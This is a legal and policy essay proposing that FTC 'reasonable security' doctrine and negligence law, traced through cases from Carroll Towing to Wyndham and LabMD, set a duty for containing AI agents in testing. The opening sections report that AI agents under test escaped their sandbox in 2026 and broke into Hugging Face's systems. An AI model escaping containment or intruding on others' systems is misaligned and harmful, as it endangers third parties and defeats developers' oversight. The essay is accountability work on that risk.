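# A reasonable-security duty for containing AI agents during development

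## What reasonable security means and why it is being asked of agent testing

Reasonable security is the level of protection that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer-protection agency in the United States, expects of a company that handles other people's information. The FTC judges what is reasonable by the risk, the company's circumstances and the cost of safeguards. In 2026, AI agents under test at several developers got out onto the internet and broke into other companies' systems. No US statute sets a standard for containing such tests, and reasonable security could provide one.

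In the best-known case, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed on July 21 that models it was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, according to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). On September 30 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, its rival Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The FTC then issued subpoenas, according to Washenko's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (2026). California and private plaintiffs have also started asking about containment.

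Congress has not enacted a duty of care for AI firms. In September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would create one, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A day later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a legislature without consensus and a president opposed to regulation. In October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee was still publishing principles for a future law, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). For now, regulators and courts must rely on older law, chiefly negligence law and Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce.

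### Agents, test runs and sandboxes

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions with software tools over many steps, with little human direction. A chatbot asked about a spreadsheet replies with text, while an agent may open the file, write a program to fill gaps in the data, run it, read the error message and try again.

Agent testing means running an agent to train it or measure its abilities, before or apart from its release to customers. In a test run, the developer gives the agent a task and a working computer, then scores the result. The developer uses the scores to change the model during training, but only records them during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the example of ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software.

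Developers run such tests in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep what runs inside it from reaching other systems. OpenAI's version gave each run its own isolated container with a command line, the Python programming language, a browser and a way to install software packages. Separate controls determined what the container could reach over the network. Some runs were supposed to have no internet access. Others needed software packages, so OpenAI kept internal copies of public software libraries and let the agents fetch from those. A sandbox of this kind is designed to allow some access to systems outside it, and OpenAI says its controls balanced security and usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

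Containment covers all the measures that keep an agent's actions inside the limits set for a test, including the sandbox, the passwords the agent receives, and the rules on who may halt a run. It also includes monitoring, which means recording and reviewing what the agent does so that someone can step in. A containment failure occurs when an agent under test acts on systems outside those limits.

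The difference between testing and release matters for any legal standard, because the least protected version of a model may be one that no customer ever uses. A released product has protections around the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests, standing instructions, and automatic review of what the model does. Developers deliberately remove some of these when testing for dangerous abilities, because filters would hide some of what the model can do. OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the filters it uses in its products, and the model behind most of the July intrusion was a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

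Internal use falls between testing and release. A developer's staff may use a model for months, for research or to build its successor, without outsiders knowing. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) warned that systems used this way could have wider permissions than public ones and remain invisible to regulators. They concluded that risk arises during development and that oversight has to start there. This was largely a forecast at the time, but the July incident has since provided a concrete example.

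### Negligence and the Hand formula

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. A plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused actual harm of a kind the law compensates. Under strict liability, a defendant pays even if nobody was careless.

A shipping accident illustrates the elements, and its facts are unusually close to those of an escaped agent. In January 1944 a tug was shifting barges among the crowded Manhattan piers. Two men adjusted the mooring lines of the *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour, and cast off another line nearby. Minutes later six barges broke loose and drifted downriver, where a tanker's propeller tore a hole in the *Anna C*, and it sank with its cargo. Tugs with pumps were nearby and could have kept it afloat, but no one knew it was leaking. Its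 bargee, the attendant who should have been aboard, had left the evening before.

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, divided the losses from a barge that drifted loose, was damaged in a collision and sank. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a barge owner has a duty to guard against the injuries a loose barge can do, and that the same measure of care applies when the owner claims for damage to its own vessel. The owner breached that duty by leaving the barge unattended through working hours without an excuse. The court found that an attendant would not have stopped the barges from drifting, since the men on the lines would have ignored him, so his absence did not reduce what the owner could recover for the collision. But he would have noticed the leak and called for help, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from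 the sinking, and the two companies responsible for the tug's work bore a third each.

The mooring lines correspond to a sandbox and the bargee to monitoring. A developer may still be liable for damage that attentive monitoring would have prevented, even if the sandbox failed through no fault of the developer.

To explain when an owner must keep someone aboard, Hand named three variables: the probability *P* that the barge breaks away, the gravity *L* of the resulting injury, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

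*B* < *P* × *L*.

This is the Hand formula: a person owes a precaution when it costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

Suppose a dead limb hangs over the spot where a neighbor parks. It has a 5 percent chance of falling this winter, and a fall would do $12,000 of damage, so the expected harm is 0.05 × $12,000 = $600. A tree surgeon would remove the limb for $400, which is less than the expected harm, so the tree's owner owes the neighbor that precaution. If the chance of a fall were 2 percent, the expected harm would be $240, and the owner could leave the limb alone without being careless, even if it later fell.

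Now suppose the tree surgeon also offers a $100 steel cable that would cut the chance of a fall from 5 percent to 1 percent. The cable would reduce expected harm from $600 to $120, a gain of $480 for $100, so the formula requires the owner to install it. Once the cable is in place, the formula does not require the owner to spend another $400 to take the limb down, because that would avoid only the remaining $120 in expected harm. Likewise, when a developer has several layers of protection, the value of each further safeguard depends on how much risk the others leave.

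Hand put no figures into his formula. He pointed to circumstances that raised the danger, such as short January days and wartime traffic in the harbor, and weighed against them the burden on the bargee, observing that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison." Courts rarely have good numbers for *P* or *L*, so in practice the formula is mostly useful for identifying what the parties have to argue about.

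### Why industry custom does not settle the matter

A developer accused of carelessness will naturally reply that it tested its agents the way everyone else did. The classic American answer comes from *The T.J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932), an earlier opinion by the same judge. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Norfolk to New York when a gale came up off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. A government station broadcast weather forecasts twice a day. Four other tows had taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, and the masters who testified had received the morning report or its equivalent. The evening report was worse, but the two tugs missed it because the only radios aboard were the masters' own and did not work.

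The tug owner had not supplied radios, and only one competing line had. Hand held the tugs liable anyway, because a suitable set cost little, worked reasonably well if maintained, and warned crews of dangers they could not otherwise learn about. He wrote that common practice is usually prudent, but that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. An industry cannot set its own test, because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices."

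Hand found no settled custom on carrying radios, since some tugs had sets and others did not, and he said that in such a case the court could side with the more careful. Kierans and colleagues summarize the case more broadly, as one in which going without a radio was common practice and the court overrode it. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand left open whether harbor custom should decide if a bargee had to be aboard at night. Custom is therefore evidence of due care, often strong evidence, but a defendant who follows it can still lose.

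Few companies train the most capable agents, and they disclose little about how they test them, so there is little industry custom for anyone to cite. If one developer adopts a cheap and effective safeguard, a plaintiff can use it as evidence against the others, much as one tug line's use of radios counted against the *Hooper*. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary guidance, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST, already has potential legal force in this way. That seems right, because published guidance helps to show what a competent developer should have known. But following guidance that the technology had made outdated would not protect a developer.

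### Section 5 and the consent order

The FTC (2025) explains that Section 5 bans deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. This weighing of injury against benefit resembles the Hand formula, but the FTC can act when injury is likely, whereas a negligence plaintiff must already have suffered harm.

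The United States has no general data-security law, though health care and finance have federal security rules of their own. The FTC filled the gap by bringing cases under Section 5, which does not mention computers. *“Reasonable” cybersecurity in forty-seven cases* (2024), a study by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, examined 47 of these cases, brought between 2002 and 2024. In 44 of them, the complaint used the word "reasonable" about the company's security.

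Most such cases end in a consent order, a binding settlement in which a company accepts duties, usually without admitting fault and without a court ruling on the merits. When the FTC has reason to believe that a company has broken the law, it may issue a complaint. The company can contest the complaint before an administrative judge, or sign an agreement and give up its right to appeal. If the FTC accepts the agreement, it opens the proposed order to public comment, normally for 30 days, and then decides whether to make it final. The order typically lasts twenty years and, in security cases, requires the company to run a security program with specified elements. If the company violates the order, the FTC must ask a federal court to impose any civil penalty, which can apply to each violation.

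An FTC order binds only the company that agreed to it, but other companies read it as a sign of what the FTC will call unreasonable next. What counts as unreasonable can change without a new act of Congress, as it did with passwords. Between 2008 and 2011, four FTC complaints faulted companies for not requiring regular password changes. In a study from 2009 and 2010, researchers at the University of North Carolina examined old passwords from more than 10,000 closed accounts. For 17 percent of the accounts they analyzed, someone who knew a user's previous password could guess the next one in fewer than five tries. The FTC (2016) described that research on its technology blog and advised companies to reconsider forced changes, writing that "what was reasonable in 2006 may not be reasonable in 2016." The Atlantic Council found no later complaint that demanded them. From 2022 on, three complaints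 faulted companies for not using multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity in addition to a password.

A statute that required password changes would have kept that counterproductive rule in force until Congress repealed it. The flexible approach creates uncertainty, however, because a company may learn exactly what was required of it only when the complaint arrives. Until it lost a case to the medical laboratory LabMD in 2018, the FTC brought unfairness cases over "reasonable" measures without saying what those measures were, according to *When Congress Makes No Policy Choice*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review's online forum.

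### Can the same method define adequate containment?

There are good reasons to try applying a reasonable-security duty to agent testing. An agent outside its sandbox, like a barge adrift, endangers strangers who had no dealings with its owner and no say in how it was secured. The technology also changes too fast for a fixed list of controls to stay current. A duty of reasonable care has never depended on a guarantee. Hand assumed that every vessel will sometimes break from its moorings and asked what the owner should do about that risk. The duty can therefore apply even though AI labs can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay contained, as Sabin (2026) reported in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, and researchers doubt that better security controls alone would prevent a repeat of July.

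Estimating the variables is harder. *P* rises as models become more capable, so a year of test runs without incident is weak evidence that the next model will be safe to test. *L* depends on where an escaped agent ends up. The damage at Hugging Face was limited, but Booth notes that the same behavior inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. *B* includes both the price of security staff and equipment and what developers fail to learn from restricted tests. An agent cut off from its tools cannot show what it is able to do, so a developer that tests too cautiously may release a model whose dangers it has failed to measure.

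## How the FTC built the standard case by case

When the FTC took up computer security around 2000, it had no general security statute to enforce. It started with the cases that were easiest to prove, where a company had broken its own promise.

### Broken promises

Eli Lilly, the maker of the antidepressant Prozac, ran an email service that reminded subscribers to take their medication. On June 27, 2001, an employee used a new computer program to email all 669 subscribers that the service was ending. The message listed every address in the "To:" line, so each recipient could see who else had signed up. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Eli Lilly and Company* (2002), the employee had no experience with such programs, no experienced colleague had reviewed this one, and Lilly had not tested it internally before the message went out.

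Lilly's privacy policies told visitors that its websites had "security measures in place." The FTC read this as an implied claim that Lilly took appropriate steps to protect their information. It called the claim deceptive, even though the disclosure was accidental, because Lilly had not properly trained or supervised the employee. In the settlement, as the FTC described it, Lilly agreed to put suitable staff in charge of security, identify foreseeable risks, review its security program in writing every year and adjust the program based on the findings.

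The next case involved no known leak. Microsoft's Passport service let people sign in to many websites with one password, and the company advertised its "powerful online security technology." The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Microsoft Corporation* (2002), alleged that Microsoft lacked reasonable procedures to prevent and detect unauthorized access, to look for weaknesses, and to keep the records that an investigation would need. When the FTC (2002) announced the settlement, its chairman, Timothy Muris, said, "Even absent known security breaches, we will not wait to act." Microsoft later said that much of the discussion had been about what counted as "reasonable." It said it had always thought its measures were reasonable, but it recognized that network security constantly evolves.

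The FTC treated each company's general assurance of security as a claim to have taken reasonable measures, although neither company had used the word "reasonable" in the statements the FTC quoted. The standard therefore began as an interpretation of what companies told their customers. It did not cover companies that said nothing about security, because they had made no promise about it.

### BJ's Wholesale and the move to unfairness

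BJ's Wholesale Club ran about 150 warehouse stores in the eastern United States and had about 8 million members. At checkout, it read card details from the magnetic stripe and sent them over the store's network to get the bank's approval. The same network had wireless access points for the scanners that tracked inventory.

In *In the Matter of BJ's Wholesale Club, Inc.* (2005), the FTC listed five failings. BJ's did not encrypt the card data, and stored it in files that anyone could open with a commonly known default password. It did not use readily available measures to limit wireless access, or do enough to detect and investigate intrusions. It also broke bank rules by keeping data it no longer needed for up to 30 days. A hacker could therefore have connected to a store's network wirelessly and read the card data. From late 2003, banks found that criminals had made several million dollars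 of purchases with counterfeit cards that carried the same information BJ's had stored.

The FTC alleged that BJ's failure to take reasonable measures was itself an unfair practice, without alleging that BJ's had promised anything. The law firm Kelley Drye told clients within days, in *FTC Settles Landmark Data Security Breach Case* (2005), that this was the FTC's first Section 5 case based solely on inadequate safeguards. On the day of the settlement, the FTC's new chairman, Deborah Platt Majoras, took the same position before a Senate committee. Arnold & Porter's *Recent FTC Enforcement Activity and Congressional Testimony* (2005) reported her saying that Section 5 requires companies that hold sensitive data to have procedures for securing it, if failing to do so is likely to cause substantial harm.

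In *FTC Settles Another Case for Failure to Use Reasonable Security* (2005), the legal blogger Eric Goldman wrote that it was "not exactly clear" what BJ's had done wrong, and he could not tell how its practices differed from industry standards. Under the reasoning of *The T.J. Hooper*, matching the industry would not have been a full defense, and BJ's broke the banks' own rules by keeping the data. But Goldman had a point about the other failings, because the three-page complaint gave no indication of what each fix would have cost or whether making only some of them would have been enough.

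### The unfairness test, term by term

Congress deliberately left "unfair" undefined when it created the FTC in 1914. A Senate committee had considered listing unfair practices and concluded that there were too many to define. In 1938 Congress extended the ban on unfair competition to cover practices that harm consumers. The FTC later interpreted "unfair" broadly, and in 1978 it tried to ban all advertising directed at children, partly because it considered the advertising immoral. Congress responded by cutting off the agency's funds, which shut it down for several days. In 1980 the FTC sent two senators a narrower definition based on consumer injury, and in 1994 Congress put that definition into the statute, at 15 U.S.C. 45(n). Two federal appeals courts recount this history, the Third Circuit in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015) and the Eleventh Circuit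 in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018).

The unfairness test has three conditions, each with a counterpart in negligence: substantial injury, no reasonable way for consumers to avoid it, and no benefits that outweigh it.

Substantial injury covers both the probability *P* and the gravity *L* in the Hand formula. The FTC's test differs from negligence law in that it lets the agency act on likely harm and counts only injury to consumers, whereas negligence law can also protect a business damaged by someone's carelessness. The two bodies of law agree on crimes by outsiders. After hackers stole customer data from Wyndham, a hotel company, Wyndham argued that a business cannot treat its customers unfairly when it is itself the victim. The Third Circuit rejected this argument by applying an ordinary negligence rule that a crime does not excuse conduct when the chance of that crime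 is what made the conduct careless.

The second condition, that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury, resembles the negligence rules on a victim's own carelessness, under which the owner of the *Anna C* bore a third of the sinking loss because its bargee was away. In an FTC case, though, avoidability affects whether there is a violation, rather than how much the victim recovers. The condition is usually easy to satisfy in security cases because, as the Atlantic Council notes, most consumers cannot audit a company's security. In Wyndham's case, the FTC added that the company's privacy policy had misled customers who might otherwise have stayed elsewhere.

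The third condition corresponds to the burden *B*. It may seem odd to look for the benefits of poor security, but a company that skips a safeguard saves money and may pass some of the saving on to customers. The Third Circuit described the test as a cost-benefit analysis. On one side are the probability and size of the harms consumers cannot avoid at a given level of security, and on the other is what stronger security would cost them. The court gave no formula, but in Hand's notation, leaving out a safeguard fails the test if

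(*P*₀ − *P*₁) × *L* > *B*,

where *P*₀ is the chance of a breach without the safeguard and *P*₁ the chance with it.

Suppose a retailer stores 200,000 card numbers, and a theft would cost each customer $60 in lost time and unrefunded charges, or $12 million in all. Encryption would cut the yearly chance of a theft from 4 percent to 1 percent and cost $300,000, which the retailer would pass on to customers. The expected saving is 0.03 × $12 million = $360,000, so leaving the data unencrypted fails the test. If the retailer first deleted half the numbers because it no longer needed them, encryption would save only $180,000, and leaving the rest unencrypted would pass. Keeping unneeded data, as BJ's did, can therefore count as a separate failing.

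Negligence law and Section 5 differ most in who can use them and what they can get. A victim of negligence can sue for damages, but only the FTC can enforce Section 5, as *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) explains. A first violation of Section 5 usually leads to an order about future conduct and no fine, so an FTC case may do little for people who have already lost money.

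### How a settlement becomes guidance

The FTC could have written security rules under Section 5, but bringing cases was easier. Congress requires the FTC to write such rules through a procedure that the Third Circuit called more burdensome than ordinary rulemaking.

A case often starts outside the agency. The American Civil Liberties Union petitioned the FTC over Lilly's email, and a coalition led by the Electronic Privacy Information Center complained about Microsoft's Passport. Solove and Hartzog note that the FTC has a small staff and depends heavily on consumers, the press and companies' own reports to learn of violations. Its investigations are generally not public. The FTC's decision and order in *In the Matter of Microsoft Corporation* (2002) records that the company received a draft of the complaint that staff proposed to send the commissioners.

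The complaint typically lists several failings and alleges that, "taken together," they amounted to unreasonable security. To support the list, the FTC points to well-known risks and readily available fixes. Judging the failings together makes sense, because a weak password matters less on a network that also has firewalls and good monitoring. But it also means the FTC doesn't have to show that any one omission was unlawful, so other companies have to guess which ones were decisive.

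Nearly every company then settles. Of the 154 privacy and security complaints that Solove and Hartzog reviewed, only six had no settlement, and just one FTC privacy case had produced a judicial opinion by early 2014. They write that a company that settles usually pays nothing, admits nothing and avoids the expense of a trial. A company that litigates risks setting a bad precedent, and courts at the time deferred to the FTC's reading of the law. The agency also chose its targets carefully. David Vladeck, a former head of its consumer-protection bureau, told them that staff "wouldn't bring a close case" to the commissioners.

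The FTC publishes the complaint and the order, along with a short explanation such as its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2002) in the Microsoft case. It also issues general advice, such as a 2007 guidebook that recommended that businesses use encryption, firewalls and strong passwords and have a plan for responding to breaches. According to Solove and Hartzog, privacy lawyers study this material as closely as investors study the chairman of the Federal Reserve. One of these lawyers, Chris Wolf, said he read every consent order as soon as it came out, because a company that behaves like the one in the complaint can expect an investigation. The BJ's settlement legally bound only one retailer, but the law firms Kelley Drye and Arnold & Porter both wrote to their clients about it within eleven days.

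### Wyndham and fair notice

Hackers broke into Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. The company licensed its name to about 90 independently owned hotels, and their computers connected to its network in Phoenix. In the first attack, the hackers entered through one hotel's network, guessed passwords until they got into an administrator's account, and took data on more than 500,000 accounts. The second attack went unnoticed for two months, until customers complained of fraudulent charges. Wyndham then found malware from the first attack on the systems of more than 30 hotels. It learned of the third attack from a credit card company. By the FTC's count, the hackers obtained the card details of more than 619,000 people, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud.

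The FTC sued Wyndham in 2012 for both unfairness and deception. It alleged that hotels stored card data in readable text and that Wyndham had no firewalls at critical points in its network. It also alleged that one hotel ran an operating system that had gone more than three years without a security update, and that another hotel's system could be accessed remotely with "micros," the name of the software's developer, as both user ID and password.

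Wyndham asked the trial court to dismiss the case and, when that failed, took the unfairness claim to the Third Circuit, which at this stage had to accept the FTC's allegations as true. The Third Circuit decided only whether Section 5 covered poor cybersecurity and whether Wyndham had fair notice that its own practices might be unlawful.

On the first question, the Third Circuit held that the FTC could treat inadequate cybersecurity as an unfair practice. Wyndham had warned that this power would also let the FTC regulate the locks on hotel room doors and sue supermarkets that were careless about banana peels. The court replied that a supermarket that left out so many peels that 619,000 customers fell would hardly deserve immunity. Wyndham's more serious argument was that Congress had passed separate laws on credit reports, financial data and children's privacy, which would have been pointless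 if the FTC already had general power over data security. The court disagreed because those laws either required the FTC to act where it previously had a choice, or gave it broader powers and easier procedures.

The court's decision on fair notice depended on an inconsistency in Wyndham's arguments. Wyndham claimed it was entitled to know the FTC's interpretation of the law with "ascertainable certainty," a demanding standard that applies when courts defer to an agency's interpretation. But it had also argued, on seven occasions by the court's count, that the FTC had no interpretation that deserved deference. If so, the court had to interpret the statute itself, as it would any other civil law regulating business, and a much lower standard applied. Notice was fair as long as Wyndham could reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unlawful.

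On the facts alleged, Wyndham could easily have foreseen liability. The FTC alleged that it had no firewalls or encryption at all in places where they mattered, rather than weak ones. The court wrote that after the second attack, the risk of liability should have been "painfully clear." The 2007 guidebook had warned against many of the same practices, and a 2006 complaint against CardSystems, a payment processor, had listed closely similar failings.

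The ruling gives limited guidance on what security is required. The court never decided whether Wyndham's practices were unfair, and it accepted that in borderline cases a company could not be sure whether its security met the standard. A company with some firewalls and some monitoring would have had a better argument that it lacked fair notice. Even so, *Third Circuit to Wyndham Part I* (2015), from the law firm Orrick, advised companies to keep adapting their security programs to the FTC's consent decrees and guidelines.

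### LabMD and the unenforceable order

LabMD was a small medical laboratory that tested samples for cancer. In about 2005 someone, probably its billing manager, installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on her work computer, against company policy. She had set her documents folder to be shared, and from July 2007 to May 2008 the folder held a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and test codes of 9,300 people. Tiversa, a security company, downloaded the file and tried to sell LabMD its services, falsely claiming that the file had spread and that others were searching for it. LabMD declined, and in 2009 Tiversa arranged for the file to reach the FTC.

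The FTC filed a complaint in 2013 listing seven general failings in LabMD's security. An administrative judge dismissed the case because the FTC had not proved that anyone had suffered substantial injury or was likely to. In 2016 the commissioners overruled him. They found that the disclosure was itself a harm to privacy, and that exposing the file to millions of LimeWire users was likely to cause substantial injury. They ordered LabMD, which had stopped operating, to set up a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. The FTC had used much the same wording in its settlements.

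LabMD appealed, and in June 2018 the Eleventh Circuit threw out the order. Judge Tjoflat reasoned that an unfair practice must violate a well-established policy found in the Constitution, a statute or the common law. The FTC had not said where its standard came from, but he thought it was "apparent" that the source was the common law of negligence. The court assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's carelessness had been an unfair practice, and it left open whether anyone had been injured.

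The court rejected the remedy. An order must be specific, because in 2018 a company that disobeyed one faced a penalty of up to $41,484 per violation, or per day if the violation continued. Tjoflat imagined the FTC returning to court to complain that LabMD had failed to adopt some measure *x*. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable program does not need *x*, and the FTC's equally qualified expert says that it does. The judge cannot tell from the order who is right. If the judge requires *x* anyway, the FTC can come back for *y* and then *z*, until the court is in effect managing the company. He suggested that a narrower complaint about LimeWire alone could have led to an enforceable order to stop employees from installing unauthorized programs.

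The decision had implications well beyond LabMD because, as Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018) pointed out, most of the FTC's existing data-security orders contained similar language. The FTC has since written more specific orders, according to the Atlantic Council.

The two appeals courts' rulings on vagueness are compatible. The Third Circuit considered whether a general standard could be used to judge what Wyndham had already done, with all the facts before the court. The Eleventh Circuit considered whether the FTC could repeat that standard in an order against LabMD and then seek penalties under it. A regulator could therefore accuse a developer of failing to contain an agent reasonably, but an order telling the developer only to "contain agents reasonably" would probably fail in the Eleventh Circuit. However, Tjoflat required unfairness to have a basis in established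 law, while the Third Circuit did not. A duty drawn from negligence should satisfy both courts.

### Are settlements a kind of common law?

Judges build common law by deciding one case after another. Solove and Hartzog argue that the FTC's privacy and security settlements work the same way, even though almost no judge has ruled on them. The FTC generally treats like cases alike, companies rely on earlier cases to predict later ones, and standards that were once vague have become specific enough to resemble rules. Their description of how lawyers behave is hard to dispute, given how quickly the firms reacted to BJ's.

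Critics object that a settlement binds only the company that signs it. Solove and Hartzog agree that this is formally true, because courts interpret consent orders as contracts. After the FTC wins a contested case, the FTC Act lets it seek penalties from other companies that knowingly engage in the same practice, although Tjoflat notes that they may still dispute that the practice is unfair. A consent order does not give the FTC this power.

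The other main objection is about notice. Michael Scott, quoted by Solove and Hartzog, wrote that the FTC's data-security cases were "seemingly filed at random" and that companies could learn little from them about how to avoid the next one. Gerard Stegmaier and Wendell Bartnick argued that the lack of authoritative guidance might deny companies the fair notice that the Constitution requires. Rybnicek and Wright (2014), in *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act*, declared the common-law method a failure and called for formal guidelines. Wright was an FTC commissioner at the time, but their subject was unfair competition, where the FTC applies a different part of Section 5. The Mercatus Center's *Informational Injury in FTC Privacy and Data Security Cases* instead urged the FTC to move closer to a true common-law approach.

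Solove and Hartzog respond to the charge of randomness by arguing that the cases developed in a predictable direction, from general standards to specific ones, much as judge-made law does. They also cite Vladeck's statement that the FTC would not sue a company whose practices were arguably reasonable. If he was right, a company that makes a serious effort has little to fear. But Vladeck was describing his own former agency, and outsiders cannot easily check his claim because the agency's investigations are mostly confidential. The high settlement rate also doesn't show that the FTC was usually right, because the reasons Solove and Hartzog list for settling, such as the cost of a trial and the absence of a fine, would also apply to a company with a good defense.

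The Third Circuit agreed with Wyndham that consent orders were "of little use" for working out what the law requires, because they contain no admission of liability and mostly set future duties. But it found complaints more helpful, since they show what the commissioners believe fails the cost-benefit test, even if they do not identify which failings were decisive. The court had some sympathy for companies that had not known to consult these documents. When it asked whether the FTC had ever told the public to read complaints and consent decrees for guidance, the agency could not give an example.

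That seems the right way to use the record, although the record is less complete than ordinary common law. Courts publish decisions in which the defendant wins, and those decisions show how much care was enough. A barge owner could learn from *Carroll Towing* that an attendant had to be aboard during working hours and that the court had not required one at night. The FTC publishes complaints against companies it believes fell short, but generally discloses nothing about those it investigated and left alone. A company can learn from two decades of complaints that unencrypted card data and default passwords are likely to get it into trouble, but not how much security would be enough.

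## How the FTC shows that security was unreasonable

An FTC complaint is the closest thing to a written statement of what reasonable security requires. But it contains only allegations, and when a company settles, no judge decides whether they are true.

Most FTC security complaints have the same parts. Numbered paragraphs describe the business, quote its promises about security, list its failings, recount the breach and set out the injury to consumers. A sentence or two usually alleges that the company could have prevented these problems with readily available, inexpensive measures. The formal charges, or counts, come last.

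The failings and the sentence on cost are the best guide to the standard. Each failing implies a precaution that the FTC believes a reasonable company would have taken. In the Hand formula, the paragraphs on injury describe *L*, the sentence on cost is the FTC's claim that *B* was small, and any earlier warnings show that the company could have known *P* was high.

### The practices that recur

The Atlantic Council's researchers compiled these failings from two decades of complaints. They started with 306 consumer-protection cases tagged "privacy and security" in the FTC's online library and kept those that involved a weakness in a computer system or a break-in by an outsider. This ruled out careless disposal of records, physical theft and misconduct by insiders. They also dropped any case that relied on another law, such as the children's privacy statute, to see what Section 5 could support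 by itself. That left 47 cases. In three of them, the FTC had accused the company only of a specific false claim, such as advertising a type of encryption it did not use. The researchers read the other 44 complaints, sorted the failings into groups and checked the results with keyword searches.

The table gives the number of complaints in which the FTC cited the lack of each practice.

| Practice | Complaints (of 44) | Example of a failing |
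|---|---|---|
| Encrypt stored data | 20 | Keeping customer records in readable text |
| Block commonly known attacks | 17 | A web form that lets an attacker send commands to the database |
| Monitor and control network access | 14 | No firewall, or no review of logs |
| Train staff | 12 | Engineers with no training in security |
| Test and audit systems | 11 | Never trying to break into the company's own network |
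| Require strong passwords | 10 | Administrator passwords that were easy to guess |
| Delete data no longer needed | 10 | Keeping records indefinitely without a business reason |
| Keep a written security program | 10 | No plan for responding to an incident |
| Limit access by job | 8 | Staff who could still open source code they no longer needed |
| Oversee service providers | 8 | No contract terms requiring a supplier to protect data |
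| Handle vulnerability reports | 5 | No process for receiving warnings from outside researchers |
| Install security updates | 5 | Running software that no longer received updates |
| Use multifactor authentication | 3 | Relying on a password alone |

Some of these counts are approximate. The study's footnotes name only 14 companies for commonly known attacks and seven for written programs. The counts also reflect the FTC's choice of cases more than the importance of each safeguard. Multifactor authentication comes last, with three complaints, but all three are recent, and a company that went without it today would be taking a bigger risk than the count suggests.

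Several of these practices would also help a company contain an AI agent. In four complaints, the FTC faulted companies for failing to watch for data leaving their networks. In another, against Upromise, it alleged that the company had not tested software before distributing it, or monitored it afterward to check that it collected only the information Upromise's policies allowed. The FTC has thus dealt before with software that does more than its maker intended, though that software was far simpler than an AI agent.

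### Three kinds of evidence

The Atlantic Council identified three kinds of evidence that the FTC uses, beyond a list of failings, to show that a company should have known better: signs that the danger was foreseeable, the availability of an inexpensive fix, and the FTC's own earlier cases.

To show that a danger was foreseeable, the FTC points to expert warnings, common knowledge in the industry and earlier attacks. It used all three against the clothing company Guess, whose website was vulnerable to a well-known type of attack. The FTC alleged that the industry knew of the risk, that experts had warned about it since at least 1997, and that reports of successful attacks began in 2000. In its case against the alcohol-delivery company Drizly, it cited publicly reported incidents since 2013 in which companies had exposed passwords and access keys by storing them on GitHub, a site where programmers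 keep code.

Warnings are fairly strong evidence because a court can check when they appeared and whether people in the trade would have seen them. Relying on them also fits the reasoning of *The T.J. Hooper*, where other tows had received the storm forecast that the two tugs missed.

The FTC usually gives less evidence about cost, calling a fix "readily available" or "low-cost" without stating a price. Its complaint against TRENDnet, which sold internet-connected cameras, was more specific, alleging that free software for protecting stored login details had been publicly available since 2008. Most companies could afford free software, although installing and maintaining it takes staff time.

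The FTC also cites its earlier cases. In 2022, it told Drizly that the FTC's 2018 complaint against Uber had already described the danger of reused passwords, missing multifactor authentication and cloud-storage keys exposed through GitHub. This is somewhat circular, since the Uber complaint was itself an accusation that no court had tested. The complaint would be weak proof that the law required these precautions, but it is better evidence that Drizly could have known about the risk, because anyone who read it would have learned how a similar lapse had contributed to a real breach. The Third Circuit used the CardSystems complaint in much the same way when it decided that Wyndham had fair notice.

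### Illuminate and the warnings it had paid for

When the FTC announced *In the Matter of Illuminate Education, Inc.* in December 2025, it relied on warnings from an outside firm that the company itself had hired. Illuminate sells software that schools use to take attendance, give tests and track students' progress and behavior. The firm assessed Illuminate's network in January 2020 and gave it an overall grade of C. It found outdated software, weak login credentials, insecure settings and poor access controls, and recommended fixes. When the firm returned in February 2021, the credentials and access controls were still weak.

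On December 27, 2021, an intruder entered Illuminate's cloud systems with the access keys of an employee who had left in April 2018. Illuminate had never disabled the keys, which had administrator rights. The intruder used them to create a new account that could bypass multifactor authentication. Over the next 13 days the intruder reset passwords, deleted database resources and copied 787 backups, which contained personal information on more than 10.1 million students. Illuminate noticed on January 8, when several of its websites stopped working. It paid a ransom but did not get all the data back.

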